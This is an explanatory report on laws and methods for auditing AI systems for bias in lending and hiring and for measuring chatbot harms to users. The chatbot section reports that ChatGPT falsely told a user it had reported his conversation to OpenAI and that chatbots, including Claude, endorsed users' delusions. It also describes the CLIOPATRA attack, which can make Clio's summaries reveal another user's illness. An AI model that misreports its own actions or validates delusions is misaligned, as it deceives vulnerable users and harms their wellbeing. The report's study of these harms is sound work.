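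The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal without substantive changes. It expects lenders to save some of the money they now spend on "creating, testing, validating, and auditing models" for disparate impact. It also worries that liability for disparate impact pushes lenders to look at applicants' race and adjust their policies to balance the results, which it thinks may be unconstitutional. This objection concerns what a lender does after an audit. Measuring a gap in approval rates doesn't treat anybody differently, and a lender that finds one may respond by correcting an error in its risk estimates.

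According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the April rule leaves section 1002.5 unchanged. Lenders still may not ask about race, but the agency that enforces the ban no longer thinks the Act requires lenders to avoid unjustified disparities.

The change also creates a problem for self-tests, which must check compliance with the Act. If the Act doesn't cover disparate impact, a lender that surveys applicants to look for disparate impact is arguably not running a self-test. It could then lose both the privilege and its permission to ask. The lender could answer that it is looking for signs of disparate treatment, which the Act still forbids, and that a large gap may be one such sign. This is a good answer, but a careful lender would write that purpose down before starting the survey.

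A rule based on intent may also add to companies' fear that an audit will become evidence against them. If a lender learns from an audit that a model input works mainly as a proxy for race and keeps using it, a plaintiff could cite the audit as a sign of intent, although knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it.

### Data on small-business loans

Small-business lending is the one area where the United States has decided to collect more demographic data. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to report data on applications from small businesses and from businesses owned by women or minorities. One aim was to help enforce fair lending laws, according to CFPB's *Small business lending rulemaking*. The CFPB issued its first rule in 2023, with provisions to shield some of the demographic data from underwriters, the staff who decide on loans. Lenders sued,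 and courts suspended the compliance deadlines for those involved in the cases (CFPB, 2026). The CFPB then postponed the deadlines for all lenders.

On 1 May 2026 the CFPB issued a narrower rule, with compliance from 1 January 2028, more than seventeen years after Congress asked for the data. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* describe the main changes:

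| | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loans a year before a lender must report | 100 | 1,000 |
| Largest annual revenue of a "small business" | $5 million | $1 million |
| Farm loans and merchant cash advances | Covered | Excluded |
| Lenders covered, approximately | 2,500 | 280 |

(A merchant cash advance is money that a business repays out of its future sales.)

NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for lending in poorer communities, counts only 181 banks and credit unions that still have to report, about 2% of the total. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Finalizes Revised 1071 Rule* (2026), the CFPB emphasizes that raising the threshold to 1,000 loans still leaves 92% to 93% of small-business loans covered, down from 94% to 95%. Both figures can be right because a few large lenders make most of the loans.

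The higher threshold does little harm to studies of the whole market, but it makes it much harder to find out whether a particular small bank discriminates. How much evidence is lost depends on the bank's size. Suppose a bank approves half of its applications and receives a tenth of them from minority-owned firms. If it makes 100 loans a year, it receives 200 applications, 20 of them from such firms, and one year's data would reliably reveal only a gap in approval rates of about 33 percentage points or more. For a bank just below the new threshold, with 2,000 applications, the data would reveal a gap of about 10 points. Exempting the smallest lenders therefore sacrifices almost no useful evidence about each one, but a threshold of 500 loans would still have covered some banks whose figures could have been informative.

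GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) reports that, by the CFPB's own estimate, the effects will include savings of $166 million to $181 million a year for lenders and less data for fair lending enforcement. The CFPB also counts as a benefit that public analysis of the data will pose less risk to lenders' reputations. Some of that risk comes from people misreading raw approval rates, but allowing public scrutiny is much of the reason for publishing the data.

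### Whether lenders still have reason to test

A lender's reasons to look for disparate impact now depend largely on what it sells and where.

Mortgage lenders have the strongest reasons to test for disparate impact, and they have the data on borrowers' race and sex to do it. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision still allows disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation, but as NCLC points out, a repeal would not overturn the Court's decision.

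For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, state law matters more. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. A lender that uses one model nationwide may find it simplest to test it against the strictest state's law. The CFPB says that state laws and the Fair Housing Act will limit how much its rule changes lenders' behaviour.

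The Federal Reserve Board still has authority over many businesses that mainly sell and service vehicles, including some car dealers. It has its own version of Regulation B for them, which the CFPB's April rule does not amend.

The courts could also reject the April rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, has asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down, and the suit that other groups filed in October also challenges it. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Two federal appeals courts have held that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those judgments on other grounds. Two more have assumed that the Act covers it without deciding the question.

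But the Act weakens this threat by protecting lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A lender that stopped testing in July 2026 could try to rely on this protection for its later loans, though it would not help in a case under state law.

Lenders also have a commercial reason to test, because an audit can reveal mispriced loans like those in the study by Coots and colleagues. The CFPB expects lenders to keep looking for profitable customers they have overlooked. Some will, but profit alone will not lead lenders to look for every disparity that matters, because an error that barely reduces a lender's profit can greatly harm the people it rejects.

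A car lender that wants to test under New York law still can't simply ask its customers about race. A test designed only to check compliance with state law is not a self-test under Regulation B, and its results would not be privileged in a case brought only under state law. States could help by requiring lenders to collect the data, since Regulation B allows lenders to collect information that state or local law requires. Until they do, most lenders that want group labels will have to estimate them from names and addresses. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep using such estimates to check their compliance, but it declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

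## Bans on using protected attributes to correct a model

An employer that has lawfully measured a disparity in its hiring model may need applicants' race or sex again to remove it, and using them for that purpose may itself be disparate treatment. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) warns that reducing either disparate treatment or disparate impact can make the other worse. The legal risk depends on how the developer uses the attribute:

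- The model receives each applicant's group as an input and uses it to calculate a score.
- The model doesn't receive the group, but the employer applies a different cut-off score to each group.
- The developer trains several models without the group labels, then uses the labels to compare them and pick one.
- The developer uses the labels during training to penalise the model for disparities, but the finished model never receives them.

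*How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) separates methods that need a person's protected attributes at the time of the decision from those that need them only during development. The first kind is harder to defend in both American and European law.

### Inputs and separate cut-offs

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against job discrimination, forbids employers to treat people differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that feeds applicants' race into its model does this, even if it only wants more accurate predictions. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) notes that the ban covers "statistical discrimination", which means using a protected attribute to estimate something else, such as productivity.

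Using separate cut-offs for different groups breaks a more specific rule. In the 1980s, some American public employment offices ranked applicants on an aptitude test against members of their own racial group. According to the National Academies, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 could both be at the 70th percentile of their groups, and so have the same priority for a job. The Labor and Justice departments disagreed about whether this was legal.

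Section 703(l) of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991, bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results because of race or the other characteristics that Title VII protects (U.S. Code, 2011). It is debatable whether a model that scores CVs is an employment test, but separate cut-offs would probably break the general ban on disparate treatment anyway. Estimating applicants' race doesn't avoid the problem, because treating people differently based on a guess about their race can also be disparate treatment (*Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, 2022).

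American law is more flexible about age and disability, which section 703(l) doesn't mention. Federal law lets an employer favour older workers over younger ones, and it bars people without disabilities from suing over an employer's preference for disabled applicants. An employer could therefore lower a cut-off score for applicants over 50 without breaking federal law, although some state laws also protect younger workers.

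### Ricci and the importance of timing

The leading case on correcting a disparity is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam. White candidates did better than others, and the city would have promoted no Black firefighters if it had used the results. The city threw the results out because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Court ruled 5–4 that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had done well.

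Under *Ricci*, an employer may take a race-conscious step to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. Besides a large gap in pass rates, the employer needs strong evidence that the test wasn't related to the job, or that it had refused an equally good alternative. The U.S. Supreme Court (2009) chose this standard partly because it fits with the ban on adjusting test scores by race.

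But the Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. A recruiter that scores this year's applicants, sees a racial disparity and then switches models is in much the same position as New Haven, because particular people lose interviews they had already earned. If the recruiter instead compares models on last year's applications, before anyone new has applied, no one loses an interview they had earned. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) argues that the decision leaves room for hiring models that take account of bias.

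### Choosing between finished models

Disparate impact law gives employers a reason to compare models. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out the three steps of a claim. The plaintiff first shows that a neutral practice has a disparate impact, and the employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer's purpose.

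Such alternatives are often available, because equally accurate models can make different mistakes. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) infers from this that making a model fairer doesn't always make it less accurate. Suppose 800 people from group A and 200 from group B apply for a job, and 40% of each group are suitable. Model 1 relies heavily on an unbroken work history, and Model 2 relies more on a short work sample.

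| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 320 (40%) | 300 (37.5%) |
| Selected from group B | 50 (25%) | 70 (35%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Suitable people selected | 240 + 45 = 285 | 225 + 60 = 285 |
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 200 |

Each model selects 370 people, 285 of them suitable, and is 80% accurate, but only Model 2 passes the four-fifths test. Neither model uses group membership as an input, and the developer needed group labels only to compare the results. Some people still lose out under Model 2, which selects 15 fewer suitable people from group A than Model 1 does.

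Some researchers think companies should have to look for less discriminatory models. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes the argument that an employer can hardly call one model a business necessity when many others work equally well. Sceptics reply that the search would never end, because there might always be a better model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) addresses this objection with a procedure for showing that a company has searched enough.

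A developer can reasonably stop retraining a model at some point because additional attempts bring smaller and smaller improvements. Suppose each retrained model is equally accurate, and the measured impact ratios follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The best of 10 models will have a ratio of about 0.81 on average, the best of 100 about 0.85, and the best of 1,000 about 0.88. Switching to a different type of model may help more than retraining the same type, so *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different types too.

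Part of the improvement is luck. If half the variance in scores comes from which people happened to be in the test sample, a model that scored 0.85 will average about 0.80 on new applicants. The developer needs a second labelled sample to measure this drop, so a careful search requires more data on protected attributes than a single audit does.

Plaintiffs have a harder time than employers finding a less discriminatory alternative to a hiring model. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, the straightforward methods require the trained model or much of its training data, which employers usually have and rejected applicants don't.

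### Penalties during training

A developer can also build the comparison into training, by making the computer minimise

L(θ) + λ × (S_A(θ) − S_B(θ))²

Here θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, L is the model's average error, and S_A and S_B are the two groups' selection rates. In practice developers often use average scores instead of selection rates, since they change more smoothly. The weight λ determines how much a disparity counts, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

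If L is the share of wrong decisions, the total loss is 0.20 + 0.0225λ for Model 1 and 0.20 + 0.000625λ for Model 2, so Model 2 has the lower loss for any positive λ. Suppose a Model 3 selects the two groups at equal rates but makes 220 wrong decisions. Its total loss is 0.22, which is lower than Model 2's only if λ is above 32. By choosing λ, the developer decides how much accuracy to give up for a smaller disparity.

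Scholars disagree about whether a model can produce disparate treatment if it doesn't receive each person's group when it makes a decision. Many computer scientists assume that such a model can't treat people differently by group. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* disputes this for models that classify photographs. It describes a system that explicitly estimates each person's group and adjusts the cut-off accordingly, and argues that other fairness methods implicitly behave the same way. A hiring model could do something similar if it learned to recognise one group from the wording of CVs and raised that group's scores.

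*On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) takes nearly the opposite view, calling it "highly contestable" to equate disparate treatment with using protected attributes in an algorithm, because the legal question is whether somebody intended to discriminate. This argument is a weak defence of separate cut-offs for each group, since American courts treat an openly group-based rule as disparate treatment however good the motive. It is a better defence of training penalties, which apply one scoring rule to everyone. A developer's legal position is strongest when the penalty corrects a known fault in the training data, and weakest when the developer sets λ to reach a chosen racial balance.

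This dispute is about what the law forbids. If it forbids only sorting individuals by race, training penalties and comparisons between models are mostly safe. If it also forbids any decision made to change the racial balance, even picking Model 2 is risky.

In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, takes the stricter view that even race-neutral steps are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Among other authorities, it cites Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's decision not to hear a challenge to a school's race-neutral admissions policy.

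The opinion seems inconsistent on this point. It accepts that an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. But an employer can hardly look for such a practice without comparing racial outcomes, and if the employer then adopts Model 2 because it has less disparate impact, the opinion seems to treat that as discrimination against group A.

The opinion also narrows what counts as an alternative by requiring it to be "equally effective", including in cost. Those words are not in the statute, and the opinion adds them in brackets when it quotes the provision. It cites a Supreme Court decision of 5 June 1989 as support, although Congress told courts in 1991 to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. Model 2 would pass even the opinion's test, but a model that made 205 wrong decisions instead of 200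 might not.

### Positive action in Europe

EU law forbids direct discrimination, the rough equivalent of disparate treatment. Employers can rarely justify it unless it is based on age, and accuracy is generally not a valid justification. In 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers use sex to set premiums when statistics supported the difference. A recruiter that used ethnicity as an input, or set a separate cut-off for each ethnic group, would normally be discriminating directly.

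The main exception is positive action, which EU law lets member states take to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected attribute. The Court's leading judgments concern women in public jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that gave women automatic preference over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference, because a man's individual circumstances could still outweigh it. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a rule that gave preference to adequately qualified women over better qualified men.

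A lower cut-off for one group looks most like the rule in *Abrahamsson*, because it automatically passes over people with higher scores. A developer might reply that a biased score doesn't show who is better qualified, which is a good reason to correct the score but a poor reason to add a fixed bonus that some members of the group don't need. Where national law permits positive action, a recruiter could more safely use group membership to decide between equally qualified applicants, with a person considering each case, though this would do little to reduce a large disparity.

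Comparing models before use is much easier to defend. An employer can justify indirect discrimination only if its practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, and it's hard to call Model 1 necessary when Model 2 is available. Training penalties are probably lawful for similar reasons, at least when they reduce accuracy only slightly, but the Court has not ruled on them. The AI Act's exception for correcting bias permits organisations to process sensitive data but doesn't authorise them to treat people differently, so it doesn't settle whether these methods are lawful.

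### The federal retreat outside credit

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*). According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), agencies must give disparate impact cases low priority and review existing ones, and the Attorney General must repeal or amend the relevant rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department changed its own version of those rules in December 2025.

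The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has since stopped pursuing disparate impact cases and rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. In October 2026, SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* reported that the agency had also rescinded guidance warning employers that criminal record checks can have a disparate impact.

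In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which companies with at least 100 employees count their staff by race and sex. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, thinks the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. Critics say the agency would lose an important way to spot patterns of discrimination. The loss for bias audits would be smaller, because a count of employees doesn't show whom a company rejected.

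The other change matters more for audits. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule and tell employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect each group. Title VII, unlike Regulation B for lenders, doesn't ban employers from asking applicants about race, so employers could keep collecting this data if the guidelines were withdrawn, but they would have less reason to.

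Employers used to test for disparities mainly so they could fix them before the government or a plaintiff found them. The government is now unlikely to sue over a disparity, but it might sue an employer for how it corrected one. A commentator at The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, expects the EEOC to bring cases against companies that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate impact claims.

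Most of the other risks remain. The June opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and workers can still sue under Title VII. Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that courts should reject the opinion because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute. In their abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they say the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. The opinion also doesn't cover age, and it accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination.

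Employers may already be doing less bias testing. *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that labour economists have seen fewer new clients seek broad audits in recent years. This is the impression of only a few consultants, and one firm also saw more interest in detailed analyses by race, sex and age together, including effects on white men. A lawyer quoted in the article tells clients that many of their present decisions won't reach court until after Trump has left office. An employer that stops testing now may therefore have to defend its present decisions under a different administration.

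### California, New Jersey and Colorado

California does not require employers to test automated hiring tools for bias, but testing can help them defend against a discrimination claim. Since October 2025, the state's employment regulations have treated evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant to such claims. The quality of the test, how recent it was and what the employer did about the results also matter. Employers must keep data from these tools for four years, so an auditor can examine old decisions whose records a European company might have had to delete.

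In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that cover automated tools in employment, housing, lending and other areas. The rules don't require every employer to run an audit, but employers are liable for unjustified disparities even if they were unintentional. Without measuring disparities, an employer can't easily find or defend them.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required many companies to assess high-risk systems for discrimination every year. The legislature postponed the Act to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations and human review instead of compulsory assessments. Colorado's general anti-discrimination law still applies to decisions made with AI.

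The federal government could also challenge state rules. The 2025 order directs the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact. Title VII leaves state laws in place unless they require or permit something it forbids. If courts held that replacing a model to change the racial balance is intentional discrimination, an employer could argue that Title VII overrides any state rule requiring it to switch from Model 1 to Model 2.

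## Measuring harm to users: private conversations, children's data and illegal images

To measure the harm when a chatbot encourages someone's delusions, a person or a model has to read what the user wrote, because there is only a conversation to examine and not a list of decisions like the one a bias audit starts from.

Users sometimes tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. After her death, the chat log was the best evidence of what she had been thinking and how the chatbot had replied.

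The same logs contain users' questions about their health, sex lives and politics. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touch on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026).

### Who may read the logs

In Europe, a developer that screens conversations for suicide risk creates new health data, because a warning flag is a statement about someone's health, even if it is wrong. This applies whether a model or a person reads the conversations.

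The developer therefore needs an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR, and none fits well. Article 4a of the AI Act covers only bias. The GDPR's exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person can't give consent. The developer could ask users for explicit consent, but people who are having delusions may be the least likely to agree to be checked for them.

American law restricts developers less. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, insurers and their contractors, but not to ordinary consumer chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further by covering health information that a company infers and requiring consent to collect more than the requested service needs.

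Other state laws push companies towards screening. New York and California require operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, California's operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without including personal information. These counts will be useful, but a company whose detector misses most cases will report a misleadingly low number.

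Outside researchers have a harder time getting logs. In Europe they need their own exception to Article 9, and the research exception requires a statute. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines. In a recital to the 2026 reform, the European Parliament and Council accept that an AI system can qualify as a very large platform or search engine, but this doesn't help researchers who want data from smaller services. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops services that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing their contents without consent. It is unsettled whether the Act covers chatbots, but even if it doesn't, no federal law gives researchers a right to chatbot logs.

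### What companies have published

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and estimated how often such conversations occurred in real traffic. The last column applies OpenAI's percentages to 800 million weekly users, as Platformer did at the time.

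| Possible sign of | Weekly users | Messages | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. In the suicide figures, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

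OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change these numbers a lot. Write π for the true share of users at risk, s for the share of them the detector catches, and f for the share of everyone else it flags by mistake. Then

share flagged = s × π + f × (1 − π)

Suppose the detector flags 0.15% of users and catches 80% of real cases. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users, the true share is about 0.06%, or 500,000 people. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, the true share is about 0.18%, or 1.4 million. OpenAI did not publish either error rate or its sample size, or say whether it had corrected its figures for mistakes. Its figures are good evidence that the problem affects a very large number of people, but the exact number remains uncertain.

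OpenAI also said that an update to GPT-5 had reduced what the company defines as unsatisfactory replies in real traffic by 65% for mental health and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so there is no agreed standard to measure against. The figures also don't show what happened to the users afterwards.

OpenAI has since published less about how common distress is among its users. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but no new estimates of prevalence. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests taken from real use. Because the comparison covers only difficult requests, it can't show how common they are.

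*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic and two outside research groups, is the largest newer study. It used a model to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In some conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED".

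One company counted conversations and the other counted users per week, so this figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.07%. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, at random, and every user had ten conversations a week, about 1% of users would have a harmful one each week. The share would be much lower if the same few people had all the harmful conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that relies on complaints will therefore miss many of these cases, and training on the ratings may make them more common.

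### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside OpenAI can check the 0.15% figure by applying the same definitions to the same conversations. Outsiders also depend on the company to look for the right harms. According to the Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress.

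Researchers can study some chat logs without the companies' help because users share them. Allan Brooks, a man with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral while talking to ChatGPT. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the whole log and found that ChatGPT had falsely told Brooks it had reported the conversation to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). A wider analysis of chats from delusional users found that chatbots frequently reinforced their beliefs (Harrison Dupré, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, 2026). Shared logs show how conversations go wrong but can't show how often, because people usually share a log when something has gone wrong.

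*“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the cases linked to chatbots involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. This suggests that people who have not had psychosis before are the group to worry about most. But hospitals see only people ill enough to need treatment, and staff learn about the chatbot only if someone mentions it.

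Lawsuits may reveal more, because a judge can order a company to hand over logs that no researcher could obtain. A California court has combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding. The public may still see little of this material, since the logs contain private details about people who have been harmed or have died.

### Counting conversations without reading them

Anthropic's system for analysing conversations, Clio, tries to avoid human readers. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

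1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers together.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes groups that still reveal something private.
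6. Staff see the titles, summaries and totals, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category. A check on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. Running Clio cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations in 2024.

The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous totals, so a company can share them with researchers. But the method's first step still processes personal data, which Article 9 can prohibit.

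Anthropic drops some of Clio's privacy protections when it uses the tool to look for people who break its rules. Those runs skip the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This is unavoidable if the aim is to stop a particular person, but it means Clio has two quite different levels of privacy.

In 2026 the company renamed the system Anthropic Insights and gave access to three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations and was free to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that none of the groups saw a raw conversation.

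This is an improvement on reading a company's own report, but the researchers couldn't check the model's answers against the text. They tested their questions on a public set of chats, and some that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the company removed one question from Oxford's results for this reason. A careless question can also make a chatbot look far more harmful than it is because, as the appendix warns, a model told to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial.

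Discarding small groups also hides rare harms. A harm will usually disappear if it occurs in fewer conversations than the minimum group size. In a sample of 250,000 conversations with a minimum of 50, the threshold is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially. If the minimum were 500, the threshold would be 0.2%, and a pattern found in one in 1,000 conversations would no longer appear as its own group.

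A larger sample solves part of this problem. Ten times as many conversations would bring the limit back to 0.02% and cost about $1,100 more at the 2024 price. But no sample is large enough to show a harm that has affected only ten people.

A very small published percentage can be imprecise because it may rest on only a few cases. Anthropic's election study covered 250,000 conversations and estimated that about 0.002% involved requests that broke the company's election rules. If that was a simple random sample, the estimate is based on about five conversations, and the true rate could plausibly be less than a third of the published figure or more than twice as high.

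Other harms go undetected because of what the system examines. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they could not follow someone whose beliefs changed over several weeks, as Brooks's did. The outside studies left out business customers. Logs also rarely show what the user did next, such as calling a doctor or giving away their savings.

The privacy of the results is also disputed. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data Anthropic planned to publish, and failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider can sometimes make Clio's summaries reveal another user's illness by adding conversations of their own. The test used a local copy of Clio and invented medical chats. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult in practice to be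 worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that opening the system to outside researchers gives more people a motive and the information to try.

Anthropic is probably right about the risk to an average user today, because the attacker must already know a lot about the victim. But the study shows that Clio's privacy depends on attacks being difficult. Some newer systems, such as Urania, mathematically guarantee a limit on how much any one person's conversations can change the published result. Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are hard to apply to detailed written summaries, so a company that wants one may have to publish less.

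### Learning who is a child

A company can't measure how its chatbot affects children unless it knows which users are children, and American law has long given companies a reason not to find out. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Act covers services aimed at children, and any other service whose operator actually knows that a user is a child. The operator of a general-purpose chatbot can more easily claim that it didn't know if it never asks users their age.

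A company that checks ages with a passport photo or a face scan is also collecting personal information. If the user turns out to be 11, the company has already collected it without a parent's consent.

The FTC, which enforces COPPA, said in a February 2026 policy statement that it would not act against general-audience and mixed-audience services that collect personal information without parental consent solely to determine a user's age. To qualify, a service must tell users what it is doing, keep the information secure, use it for nothing else and delete it promptly. It must also choose a method that is likely to be reasonably accurate, and share the information only with companies that can protect it.

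This removes much of the excuse for not checking users' ages. But it is a promise about enforcement and doesn't change the Act, which state attorneys general can also enforce. It also covers only the age check. Once a company knows that a user is 11, it needs a parent's consent to keep collecting the child's conversations, which are the evidence of harm. Many companies will close the account instead. That protects the child from the chatbot, but it also means nobody can study what the chatbot was saying to children who lied about their age.

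COPPA does not protect teenagers aged 13 to 17, so companies have more freedom to study them. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers.

A company can estimate age from how people use its service, as OpenAI does, instead of asking everyone for identification. Suppose 5% of a million users are under 18, and the estimate correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. It would flag 45,000 minors and 47,500 adults, so more than half the people treated as children would be adults. Those adults may have to prove their age to get the adult version back, which would require collecting more data.

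The errors also make the difference in harm between minors and adults look smaller than it is. If 0.6% of minors and 0.2% of adults have a harmful conversation, the rate among users flagged as minors is about 0.39%. The company would then estimate that minors are about twice as likely as adults to have a harmful conversation, when they are three times as likely.

### Images that testers may not make

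Developers can test a model for most harms before release. Images of child sexual abuse are the exception, because making or possessing them is a crime, generally even when the purpose is safety testing.

American federal law bans knowingly producing or possessing sexual abuse images of children, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. A separate statute covers obscene drawings and other artificial images. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects some images made without any real child, but this doesn't help testers much, because they can't know whether an image will be protected until it exists.

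The federal statutes contain no exception for safety testing. They offer a narrow defence to someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. Online services that discover such images must report them to a national clearinghouse, and the law limits their liability for doing so. A company is therefore much better protected when it finds an illegal image that a user has made than when it tests beforehand whether its model could make one. Prosecutors may well decide not to charge a careful safety team, but the company's lawyers can't rely on that.

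In Britain, generating an indecent image of a child counts as "making" one. The law has exceptions for police investigations and court proceedings, but its general defence of having a legitimate reason covers possessing or showing an image, not making one. In November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers authorise chosen AI developers and child protection organisations to test models without committing an offence. The proposal was part of the Crime and Policing Bill, now the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Ministers still have to decide who may test and on what conditions, so the Act alone authorises nobody. Developers and universities without that permission remain subject to the existing law.

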